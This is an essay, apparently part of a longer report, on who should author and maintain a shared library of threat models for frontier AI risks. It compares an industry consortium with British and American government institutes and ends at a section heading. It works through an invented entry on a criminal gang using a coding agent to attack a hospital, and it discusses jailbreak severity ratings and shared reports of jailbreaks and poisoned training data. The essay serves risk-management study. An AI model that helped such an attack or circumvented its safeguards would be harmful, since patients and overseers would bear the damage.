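# Who should author and maintain a shared library of AI threat models

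## What a shared library of AI threat models is and what its custodian must do

In AI safety, a threat model is a structured account of how an actor or an AI system could cause severe harm, including who acts, what steps they take, and which AI capability would make those steps easier. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, use threat models to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for before a release. For example, a company that worries about novices growing a known pathogen will test its models on laboratory troubleshooting. Without that threat model, a company has no particular reason to run the test, and outsiders cannot tell whether it considered the danger and dismissed it or never thought of it.

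Each frontier developer now largely writes its own threat models. Several proposals would move part of that work to a common body, which would maintain a library of threat models that several developers and outside assessors use as a common reference. The body responsible for the library is its custodian. The custodian could be an industry consortium, a government institute, a standards body or an independent nonprofit. Choosing among them requires a fairly exact idea of what the custodian must do.

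The terminology is not settled. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the research nonprofit METR compares twelve developers' published policies, defines threat models as plausible pathways from a frontier system to catastrophic harm. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, treats the term as a near-synonym of "threat modelling", which the chapter avoids because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

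### What an entry contains

Each entry in the library is one threat model with its evidence, version and date. Because a pathway to harm is easy to sketch but hard to test, an entry needs seven fields: the actor, the actor's resources, the steps to the harm, the step where AI helps, the harm, the evidence, and the test that would show whether a given model has the relevant capability.

Developers often describe the threat actor vaguely, which undermines their tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two worked profiles show why a single overall grade is not enough. A radicalised microbiologist working alone knows the science but has little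 money and little skill with AI. A five-person criminal gang has money, rented infrastructure and some fluency with AI, but knows little about its target. Both would be graded "moderately capable", yet they need different tests. A test for the microbiologist, who already has the knowledge, should measure help with planning and logistics, while a test for the gang should measure how well the model fills gaps in knowledge.

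Zhang's gang can be the actor in an invented entry, which is harmless because it gives no more detail than a newspaper report. The AI system in the entry is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision.

| Field | Hospital entry, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Actor | Five criminals with an informal leader, who want money |
| Resources | Commercially available tools, rented servers, moderate funds, some skill with AI, little knowledge of hospital networks; they want payment within days or weeks |
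| Steps | Choose a regional hospital, learn how its systems fit together, get in, reach the systems that clinical staff depend on, disable them, demand a ransom |
| Step where AI helps | Learning the hospital's systems and moving from first access to the ones that matter |
| Harm | Cancelled operations and diverted ambulances, possibly deaths; the cost of the ransom and of recovery |
| Evidence | Good for the harm (past attacks on hospitals), fair for the actor (data from investigated intrusions), weak for the AI step until someone runs the test |
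| Test | Small teams with the gang's skills attack a simulated hospital network over several sessions, half of them with the agent; compare how many reach the clinical systems, and how fast |

The test measures uplift, which is how much an AI system increases an actor's chance of causing harm compared with what the actor could do without it. Using professional security researchers in the test would hide this effect, because they already know most of what the agent would tell the gang. Letting the agent work alone would measure its autonomy instead.

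Even the better-supported fields rest on proxies. Zhang bases the time tiers on figures from the security firm Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of fourteen days inside a network undetected, and that about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less. As Zhang acknowledges, those figures leave out the planning before a break-in. An entry that gave "days or weeks" without that caveat would seem more certain than it is, so evidence has its own field.

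### How a library differs from lists, incident records and tests

Many lists of risks exist. According to Zhang, the AI Risk Repository at MIT gathers more than 1,700 risks from the literature. A developer can learn from such a list that attacks on critical infrastructure need attention, but a tester can't use it to decide whom to recruit, what to simulate or what result should cause alarm.

Incident records cover only what has already happened. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques widely used by security teams, draws on real intrusions, and Zhang argues that this makes it a poor guide to actors who have not yet acted. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, an early proposal, suggested extending such catalogues to attacks that use AI models as well as attacks on them, and drawing on research about what is possible as well as on real cases. Newer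 schemes for sharing incidents have a narrower purpose. In August 2026 more than 120 organisations announced a plan for exchanging reports of AI operational failures in confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Such reports would be good evidence for the hospital entry. For an engineered pandemic there are no incidents to collect, so the threat model has to be written without them.

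A set of tests also differs from a library of threat models. The Virology Capabilities Test scores a model on 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Whether a score is frightening depends on who would be asking the questions, what they already know and what else they would need, which a threat model should describe. Several entries in the library may share a test, and some may need more than one.

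The closest existing example in form is the open library of software threat models kept by OWASP, a volunteer software security community. OWASP peer-reviews every model, and its volunteers reject the idea that secrecy makes systems safer. Openness suits their material because an account of how someone might break a web application mostly helps the people who can fix it. An account of how to make a weapon, with the hardest steps marked, could help people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could misuse it, so a library for severe AI risks cannot simply copy OWASP's approach.

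### Who writes threat models now

Developers write threat models inside their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to the results. As is typical, OpenAI does this work internally. It develops a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and an internal safety group reviews and approves it. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common subjects across the twelve policies, but coverage varies. Google DeepMind's framework spans five areas, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, covers only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

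Frameworks that cover the same threat can assume different actors. For cyberattacks, Amazon's framework describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Magic, a coding start-up, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars to spend on computing. Zhang, who collected these descriptions, found none in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. These differences matter because regulators and the public compare companies' results. A finding of "no significant uplift" for Amazon's actor does not establish the same for Magic's, and neither actor much resembles the five people in the hospital entry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the consortium that frontier developers fund and govern, also acknowledges that threat models vary between frameworks.

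*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of the state of this work. The researchers, at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention the practice, and 100% meant that it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency. They read only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for a good practice that appeared only in a research paper or in the report accompanying a model.

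Risk modelling made up a tenth of the total score. To score well, a company had to publish a model for every risk it covers (with dangerous details removed), explain its method for finding pathways, and have accountable outsiders check the result. Meta came first with 41%, then xAI with 31%, Anthropic with 29% and OpenAI with 18%. The other eight scored 15% or less, with Magic and Naver lowest at 4%. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having a precisely defined method.

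The companies' omissions are more informative than their ranking. Only Meta and xAI set out concrete scenarios or causal pathways. Stelling and colleagues found only one full risk model in any framework, xAI's five-step account of biological and chemical weapon design. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. None committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already named, or to updating its risk models with findings from red teams (testers who play the attacker).

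Even Meta's scenarios are less detailed than they look. One describes an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network, for a purpose such as ransom, at far below the black-market price. Meta pairs it with the ability to solve hard security puzzles at a professional's level. The scenario doesn't specify an attacker, and its target is probably much better defended than a regional hospital. A coding agent could fall well short of this scenario and still give the gang all it needs.

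These scores deserve some caution. They are based on published documents, so a company that keeps careful threat models private scores the same as one that has none. The scorers checked whether a practice was present but did not judge its quality. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and Anthropic and Meta have issued new frameworks since. One result remains fairly reliable despite these limits. A company that copied the best published practice on every risk-modelling criterion would still score only 49%, so a custodian who only collected what developers have published would have about half a library. The rest would have to come from developers' unpublished threat models or from new work.

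### What the EU's code requires

European rules have made risk modelling a regular duty for AI developers but do not require them to share the work. The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that it is an adequate way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

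Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must model the pathways to harm with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. They report the results to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and must update the report when events undermine it. They publish at most a summary, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

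How much those duties achieve depends on how good the state of the art is, and *A call for better risk modelling* argues that it has severe flaws. A developer could meet the standard and still have a poor threat model. The code also does not require two signatories to model the same gang or the same hospital. But signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives it has endorsed for the purpose, and a shared library could supply such information.

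### Whether a common library exists

No shared library of threat models for severe AI risks exists, at least in public, though parts of one do. METR (2025) has released a template framework into the public domain, last updated in August 2025, with its own example scenarios for developers to adapt, but the adapted copies then diverge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum also encourages developers to brief a government agency voluntarily on emerging threat models (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Neither kind of exchange produces an entry that a third party can cite. Zhang's thesis comes closer, but only proposes a public registry of actor profiles and test results under an independent auditor.

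On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over what the company called a narrow way around its safeguards. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) blames the improvised handling of that episode partly on the lack of a shared factual basis between government and industry. A shared library might have let both sides argue about the same actor and the same harm, though it would not have settled the dispute.

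There is also a case against sharing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that the many separate efforts in this field risk duplicating work and diverging, which seems to favor a common library, but it also finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. If every developer relied on one hospital entry and that entry had the wrong AI step, they would all run the wrong test. Twelve private threat models would at least contain different mistakes. This objection is a good reason to keep dissenting views in the library and let developers add their own threat models, but a weaker reason to have no library, given how little the twelve developers now publish.

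### The custodian's jobs

Suppose a hospital's security team writes to the custodian about the gang. The custodian's first job is to take in proposals like this one and to seek out others, because the people who notice a new danger may never have heard of the library. The next job is to write the entry, which needs someone who knows how extortion gangs work and someone who knows what coding agents can do. These are rarely the same person. Reviewers who had no part in the writing then check the entry. Stelling and colleagues set a sensible standard for outside review: reviewers should be accountable for the opinions they give on the final version.

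The custodian must also assign an access tier (public, restricted or classified), which determines who may read the material. A single entry may need more than one tier. Anyone could read the hospital entry as it stands, but the test results, with a list of where the agent helped most, probably belong in the restricted tier. Each release needs a version number and date so that a developer can state which entry it tested against and a regulator can check.

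Entries go out of date, so the custodian revises them on a schedule and also whenever an update trigger occurs, meaning an event, such as a test result or an incident, that requires an early review. It must also retire entries, which is easy to neglect. Once every freely downloadable model can guide a gang through a hospital's computer network, testing new models for that ability no longer separates a risky release from a safe one, and developers should spend the effort elsewhere.

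Settling disputes will probably be the hardest job. A developer may argue that its agent adds nothing to the threat because the gang could hire a consultant with the same knowledge. The hospital's insurers may disagree. Somebody has to rule, give reasons and record the dissent, knowing the ruling could delay a product worth a lot of money. Several bodies can share the eight jobs (proposing, writing, reviewing, assigning tiers, releasing, revising, retiring and settling disputes), but one of them must be accountable for the result.

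### Six tests for a candidate

The custodian needs experts in frontier models and experts in the harms that the threat models describe. General experience with AI doesn't guarantee either kind of expertise. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems and predate the frontier models that now cause concern.

Secret information is also split between developers, who hold unreleased test results and records of attempted misuse, and governments, which hold intelligence about threat actors. A body may have access to only one set of secrets.

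One useful test of a candidate's independence is whether it could release an entry that forces one of its own funders to postpone a model. If it could not, it is open to capture, in which a public-interest body is steered towards the interests of the firms it is meant to assess or constrain. Independence does not guarantee legitimacy. Developers might still ignore entries from a panel of scholars with no ties to industry, or countries with no seat on the panel might refuse to recognise those entries.

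Speed, measured in weeks from an update trigger to a revised entry, is the easiest test to quantify. The EU's code offers a rough benchmark because signatories must normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. A custodian slower than that would give developers an out-of-date entry for each new report. Stable funding is harder to judge from outside, and depends less on the size of the budget than on who can cut it off and how soon they could do so after an unwelcome entry.

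No candidate is likely to do well on all six, and how much each one matters depends on the entry. Speed and expertise matter most for the hospital gang entry, because most of the evidence is public and coding agents change by the month. For an entry on pathogens, a custodian without access to secret information could hardly fill in the evidence field.

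## Giving the library to an industry consortium

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate because six of the largest American developers already fund it and share information through it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Campus Technology (2023) reported that one of the Forum's founding aims was a public library of resources on AI safety, standards and evaluation. The Forum also lists a "shared understanding about threat models" among its objectives.

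### Who runs the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board of member representatives, and member firms' fees fund the whole organisation, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its budget is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

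Each firm has one person on the board. Of the six members listed in the annual report, four work in policy or public affairs, and the other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. They are sensible people to run a trade association, but none of their job titles suggests that they test models for dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders have no seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The founders announced in *Our purpose* an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds, and the 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board. The current version of *Our mission* doesn't mention one.

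The Forum usually says its reports are based on discussions among member firms, sometimes with outside specialists. Because those firms also provide its funding and its whole board, the Forum seems very unlikely to publish an entry that most of them oppose. It is unclear whether a single member could block one.

### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports in September 2026. None is a catalogue of threat models, though several contain material that a library could use.

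The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) is the nearest thing to a table of contents for the library. It names three domains where members' frameworks are converging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems acting against human intentions. Under its criteria, a framework should include a risk only if AI makes it worse than existing tools do and there is a credible path to severe harm that could be sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means serious harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

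The hospital gang would probably fail that last condition, because five criminals who shut down one regional hospital do terrible damage, but far less than tens of billions of dollars' worth. If the same coding agent let a thousand gangs do it, the total might qualify. So unless the custodian counted the harm across all likely attackers, the Forum's scope would tend to leave out the kind of entry that is easiest to find evidence for.

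The report describes how to do threat modelling, with forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and studies of past technologies, but it contains no finished threat models. It also lets each firm choose its own baseline, which testers compare a model with to measure uplift. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the standard steady but penalises a careful developer if others release dangerous models anyway. A baseline that moves with the market avoids that problem but lets every developer add a little risk, and the Forum warns that these small additions can compound.

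The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is more specific. All six firms look for roughly the same thing, a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. But the firms' own versions of this threshold, as they stood in May 2025, would lead to rather different tests.

| Developer | Who receives the help | Baseline |
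|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
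| Microsoft | Low-skilled, medium-skilled or expert actors, depending on the risk level | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

If a new model helps a beginner about as much as the best free chatbot already does, it adds nothing by Amazon's baseline but may add a great deal by OpenAI's. The consortium would have to choose one baseline for the library entry or give results for both.

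The word "significant" causes similar trouble. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment about how much uplift is too much, and it suggested in May 2025 that a consensus on the word would be useful. Nine months later, its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeated the suggestion for cyberattacks in almost the same words.

That cyber report is the first in the series to deal with a single domain, and its threat-modelling section is almost a set of instructions for writing a library entry. The Forum says companies should set out the steps of an attack and the assumptions behind it, including the attacker's skills and resources. They should write scenarios that specify the actor, the weakness exploited, the technique and the likely damage, then find the steps where AI would help most. The Forum also suggests linking each threat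 model to particular tests, and tells companies to revise their threat models as new intelligence and test results come in. Someone who followed these instructions would produce something very like the hospital entry, though the section doesn't include a worked example.

Members have mostly settled on two cyber thresholds: whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum acknowledges that members' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm. It also acknowledges that members haven't settled how to count help spread thinly over many novices, which is the problem of the thousand gangs. Nearly every firm treats the ability to find previously unknown software flaws as a major warning sign, and several look for the ability to break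 into well-defended systems, but a gang attacking a regional hospital may need neither.

The newest item is the Forum's proposed severity rating for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the proposal resembles CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic had published a draft of a similar scale that summer, which adds a fourth factor, how easily an attacker could find the technique, and combines the scores into five levels. Raters may raise a jailbreak's calculated level but not lower it.

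In Anthropic's worked example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner finds Log4Shell. The draft scale therefore uses a moving baseline, although Anthropic's 2025 biological threshold used a fixed one. Both choices are defensible, but a custodian would need to explain why two entries in the same library used different rules.

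A jailbreak rating is also only one piece of evidence for an entry, since it describes a weakness in the safeguards and not who would use it or for what purpose. Even with an agreed scale, developers may still dispute scores. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Gleave reports that developers listen to testers but dispute how severe the findings are and decide on their own when to fix them.

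Some of the most usable material has come from outside specialists partly funded by industry. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors, supported the Virology Capabilities Test. It also paid the research firm Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons, organised around the steps of an attack. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the fund's first manager announced its own closure. The bacterial prompts were still awaiting an information-hazard review when the annual report came out that December.

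### What members tell each other in confidence

Much of the evidence a library needs is too sensitive for a public brief. The Forum's members share some of it under their voluntary agreement of March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data), threats, and "capabilities of concern" (such as skill at weapons development or cyberattacks).

The Frontier Model Forum defines "threats" as attempts to break into AI models or manipulate them, so the category would not include a gang using a coding agent to attack a hospital. A developer could still report the agent's skill at attacking networks as a capability of concern. But the actor is half of a threat model, and the scheme has no obvious place for information about the gang unless the gang is also attacking the AI system.

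So far only the six members take part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. They may use what they receive for nine purposes, including threat detection, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. These purposes do not include publishing a common reference for outsiders, although the Forum has used shared information to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The guidance comes with datasets for testing models.

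In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May it was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives a number of reports or describes a single case, so an outsider can't tell how often members warn each other. The Forum plans to try the exchange with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

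This exchange is in tension with building a library that regulators can rely on. The May brief reasonably warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties or penalties. If a regulator could use the hospital entry to demand changes to a product, a developer might hesitate to contribute the test result that made the entry alarming. The custodian would probably have to separate raw reports from finished entries and let contributors see which parts will reach a regulator.

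The Shared AI Findings Exchange, the August 2026 plan for confidential reports of AI failures, makes the opposite choice about membership. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the group behind the plan, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had just passed 120 members. A group that large could pick up failures that six developers would never see, and those would be good evidence for entries about agents misbehaving in ordinary use. However, few companies would describe a promising route to a pathogen to 120 organisations, so the Forum's smaller group is better suited to sharing that kind of information.

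### How far the advantages go

The best argument for a consortium is that developers see new capabilities first. If a Forum member found in internal testing that its latest agent could take an unskilled team from initial access to a hospital's network through to its clinical systems, the Forum could revise the relevant entry before the agent went on sale. Any other custodian would have to wait until the developer shared the finding or until it could test the model itself.

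Developers also employ many of the people who know how to run these tests. The Forum has brought them together with outside biosafety experts in a working group that met every two months to discuss threat models, evaluations and safeguards. But the Forum has $3 million a year, so it depends heavily on its members' staff. If a member reassigned or cut its safety team, the library would be weaker, and the Forum could do little about it.

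Adoption should also be easier, because the people writing an entry would work alongside those who have to use it. The similarity between members' thresholds seems to support this, but it is weak evidence because both threshold reports mainly describe what member firms had already put in their frameworks. The Forum may have done little to make the thresholds similar.

The advantages are mostly limited to Forum members. Of the twelve developers whose safety policies METR compared, six are outside the Forum: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The library would lose expertise without them, since SaferAI's researchers found only one full risk model in any framework, and it was xAI's. No Chinese developer is a member either. Applicants must show a record of safety work as well as the ability to build or deploy frontier models. This rule is sensible for a group that handles secrets, but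 it may exclude the developers who most need a shared threat model. Excluded developers could read the public entries but would have no say in them and no access to the restricted ones.

A more serious problem is that members would be writing standards for themselves. Reports based on the common ground among six frameworks will tend to have the same gaps as those frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers, four of them Forum members, had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. This can happen without bad faith, because six companies can agree much more easily on a threshold they all already have than on one that would delay a member's next release.

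In the dispute over the hospital entry, a member says its agent adds nothing, because the gang could hire a consultant. The board that would settle this currently has one person who works for that member and five who work for its competitors. Those five may be lenient because their own companies' agents would face the same ruling, or stricter because they would be glad to see a rival delayed. Either way, the hospital has little reason to trust the result.

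One member, Microsoft, has recently asked governments to take the decisive role. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for governments to build on industry's standards and practices while keeping authority over the requirements. A consortium would still have plenty to write under this arrangement, but governments would have the final say.

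### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits a consortium even when its members mean well. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend, and the Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. A promise by six competitors to withhold any model that fails a common test would be legally riskier because it would restrict what customers can buy.

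Describing a threat is closer to sharing a warning than to restricting sales. The Forum could probably publish the gang's profile, the steps of the attack and a common test, provided each developer decided for itself how to respond to the result. A rule that no member may sell an agent that fails the test would be much safer coming from a government.

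## Giving the library to a government institute

A government can ban the sale of a dangerous agent, which a group of competitors can't safely agree to do. But the two best-known government institutes for testing AI models, one British and one American, don't have that power. They test models that developers agree to show them and publish advice that developers may ignore. The case for giving either institute the library therefore depends on what it knows, which secrets it can see and whom it answers to.

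### The British institute

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI is a directorate of the science department, so a minister ultimately controls it.

The AI Security Institute's record suggests that it could write good entries. It has published work relevant to all four risks that signatories of the EU's code must model, including a study of AI persuasion that appeared in *Science*. One project measures how far text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is close to what the hospital entry needs. Another tested seven models on two simulated networks to see how far each could get through a long attack. The institute has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biology tools from limited information, which requires people who understand both the agents and the biology.

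Some of this work would help a custodian decide when to retire an entry. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So if a company began selling an agent in January that could guide the gang through a hospital's network, the gang might be able to download an equivalent by the summer.

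The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't turned its research into a catalogue of threat models. The closest it has come to a plan for shared guidance is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers on better practices that could later inform formal technical standards.

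The statement adds that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It also lacks the power to do so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about an incident, or get any response when it disagrees with a company about safety. If AISI ruled that a coding agent does help the hospital gang, the developer could reject the ruling and keep selling the agent.

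The committee lists the lack of a legal right to see models among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and recommends filling all of them. That would make AISI a stronger custodian by giving it a right to see models, but it could also make developers less open with it. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that companies share less when sharing exposes them to penalties, and developers may currently be frank with AISI partly because it can't punish them.

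### The American institute

The American institute has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Under that name it wrote NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft for public comment that covers dangers such as a model helping someone develop a new biological weapon. The draft tied its scope to an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

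That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's new documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where the older ones used "AI". A library that had to relabel its entries after each change would be inconvenient to cite, but the changes in the institute's mission matter more.

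NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's current duties. CAISSI is industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, including any hidden backdoors. It is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

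| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | UK science department | NIST, in the US Commerce Department |
| Access to unreleased models | Developers' goodwill | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Subjects | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, manipulation | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical examples |
| Secret information | Works with national security partners | Leads unclassified evaluations; coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies |
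| Role abroad | Develops best practice with other governments | Promotes US interests and US dominance of standards |

The last row is a serious problem for a library that other countries are supposed to trust. Suppose the EU's AI Office cited the hospital entry when it demanded changes to an American coding agent. CAISI would have written the entry and would also have a duty to resist foreign rules it considered unnecessary. Even if it never changed an entry under pressure, European officials would have good reason to be suspicious of the next version.

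The focus on demonstrable risks could also leave gaps, since some of the worst threat models describe things that have never happened. But CAISSI doesn't seem to interpret "demonstrable" strictly. In October 2026 it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which offers voluntary advice on incidents where AI systems act in ways nobody intended or authorised. Manipulation, which also appears in the table, is a more likely gap, because nothing on CAISSI's list of duties clearly covers it.

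### What NIST's drafts could contribute

NIST has more experience than any AI developer of writing references that other organizations can cite. In November 2026 it released a new draft of its guide to attacks on AI systems. NIST (2026) says the guide classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its indexes let other documents refer to a specific kind of attack, as a developer would need to do with entries in the library.

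The guide covers attacks on AI systems, including agents, so it applies to someone who tricks a company's agent into leaking data, but probably not to a gang that uses an agent to attack a hospital. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement has the same gap. Both gaps probably exist because security teams have much more practice protecting software than studying what criminals might do with it.

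A second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is closer to the library's purpose. CAISSI asked for comments on it on 24 November, and it will become Special Publication 2400-801 if NIST adopts it. An agreed way to measure uplift would settle some of the differences between developers, such as their choice of baseline, and NIST has less of a stake in that choice than they do. But even with a perfect method, testers would need a threat model to decide whom to recruit.

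CAISSI also gets help from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. Meta bought a 49% stake in DualChem's publisher, Scale AI, in 2025. The stake doesn't make DualChem a bad test, and Meta may have had nothing to do with it, but a government custodian that relied on contractors could end up with some of the conflicts of interest that choosing a government was meant to avoid.

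### The framework that few people have read

The White House's handling of its own shared framework for frontier AI is a discouraging precedent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would review certain powerful models before release. The government would get access up to 30 days ahead, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government has created one in practice.

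The administration finished the framework by its own deadline of 1 August, then previewed it to selected technology companies without publishing any of it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview generally excluded smaller companies and developers of open-source models.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House to ask for publication. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without the withheld information.

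The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the administration would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

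The coalition's claim about large firms is plausible. A company that has seen the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it. Other companies may not learn what reviewers want until the reviewers ask for it. It is unclear how much this has harmed anyone, because the framework covers only certain powerful models and many small developers may never build one, but those that do would be at a disadvantage.

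There is a reasonable argument for keeping part of such a document secret. A developer that knew the reviewers' exact questions could train a model to do well on those and little else, and some tests might reveal what the government knows about an enemy's weapons. But neither concern obviously requires hiding the whole framework, including which models it covers and how long a review takes. A library also contains both sensitive and publishable material, so its entries need access tiers.

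This precedent is less damning for CAISSI for two reasons. The refusal came from the White House, while CAISSI's parent agency was publishing drafts and inviting anyone to comment on them, so it matters a great deal which part of a government holds the library. The nonprofit also had a law to sue under, whereas an outsider who wants the Frontier Model Forum's internal papers can only ask for them.

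### Buying expertise in Europe
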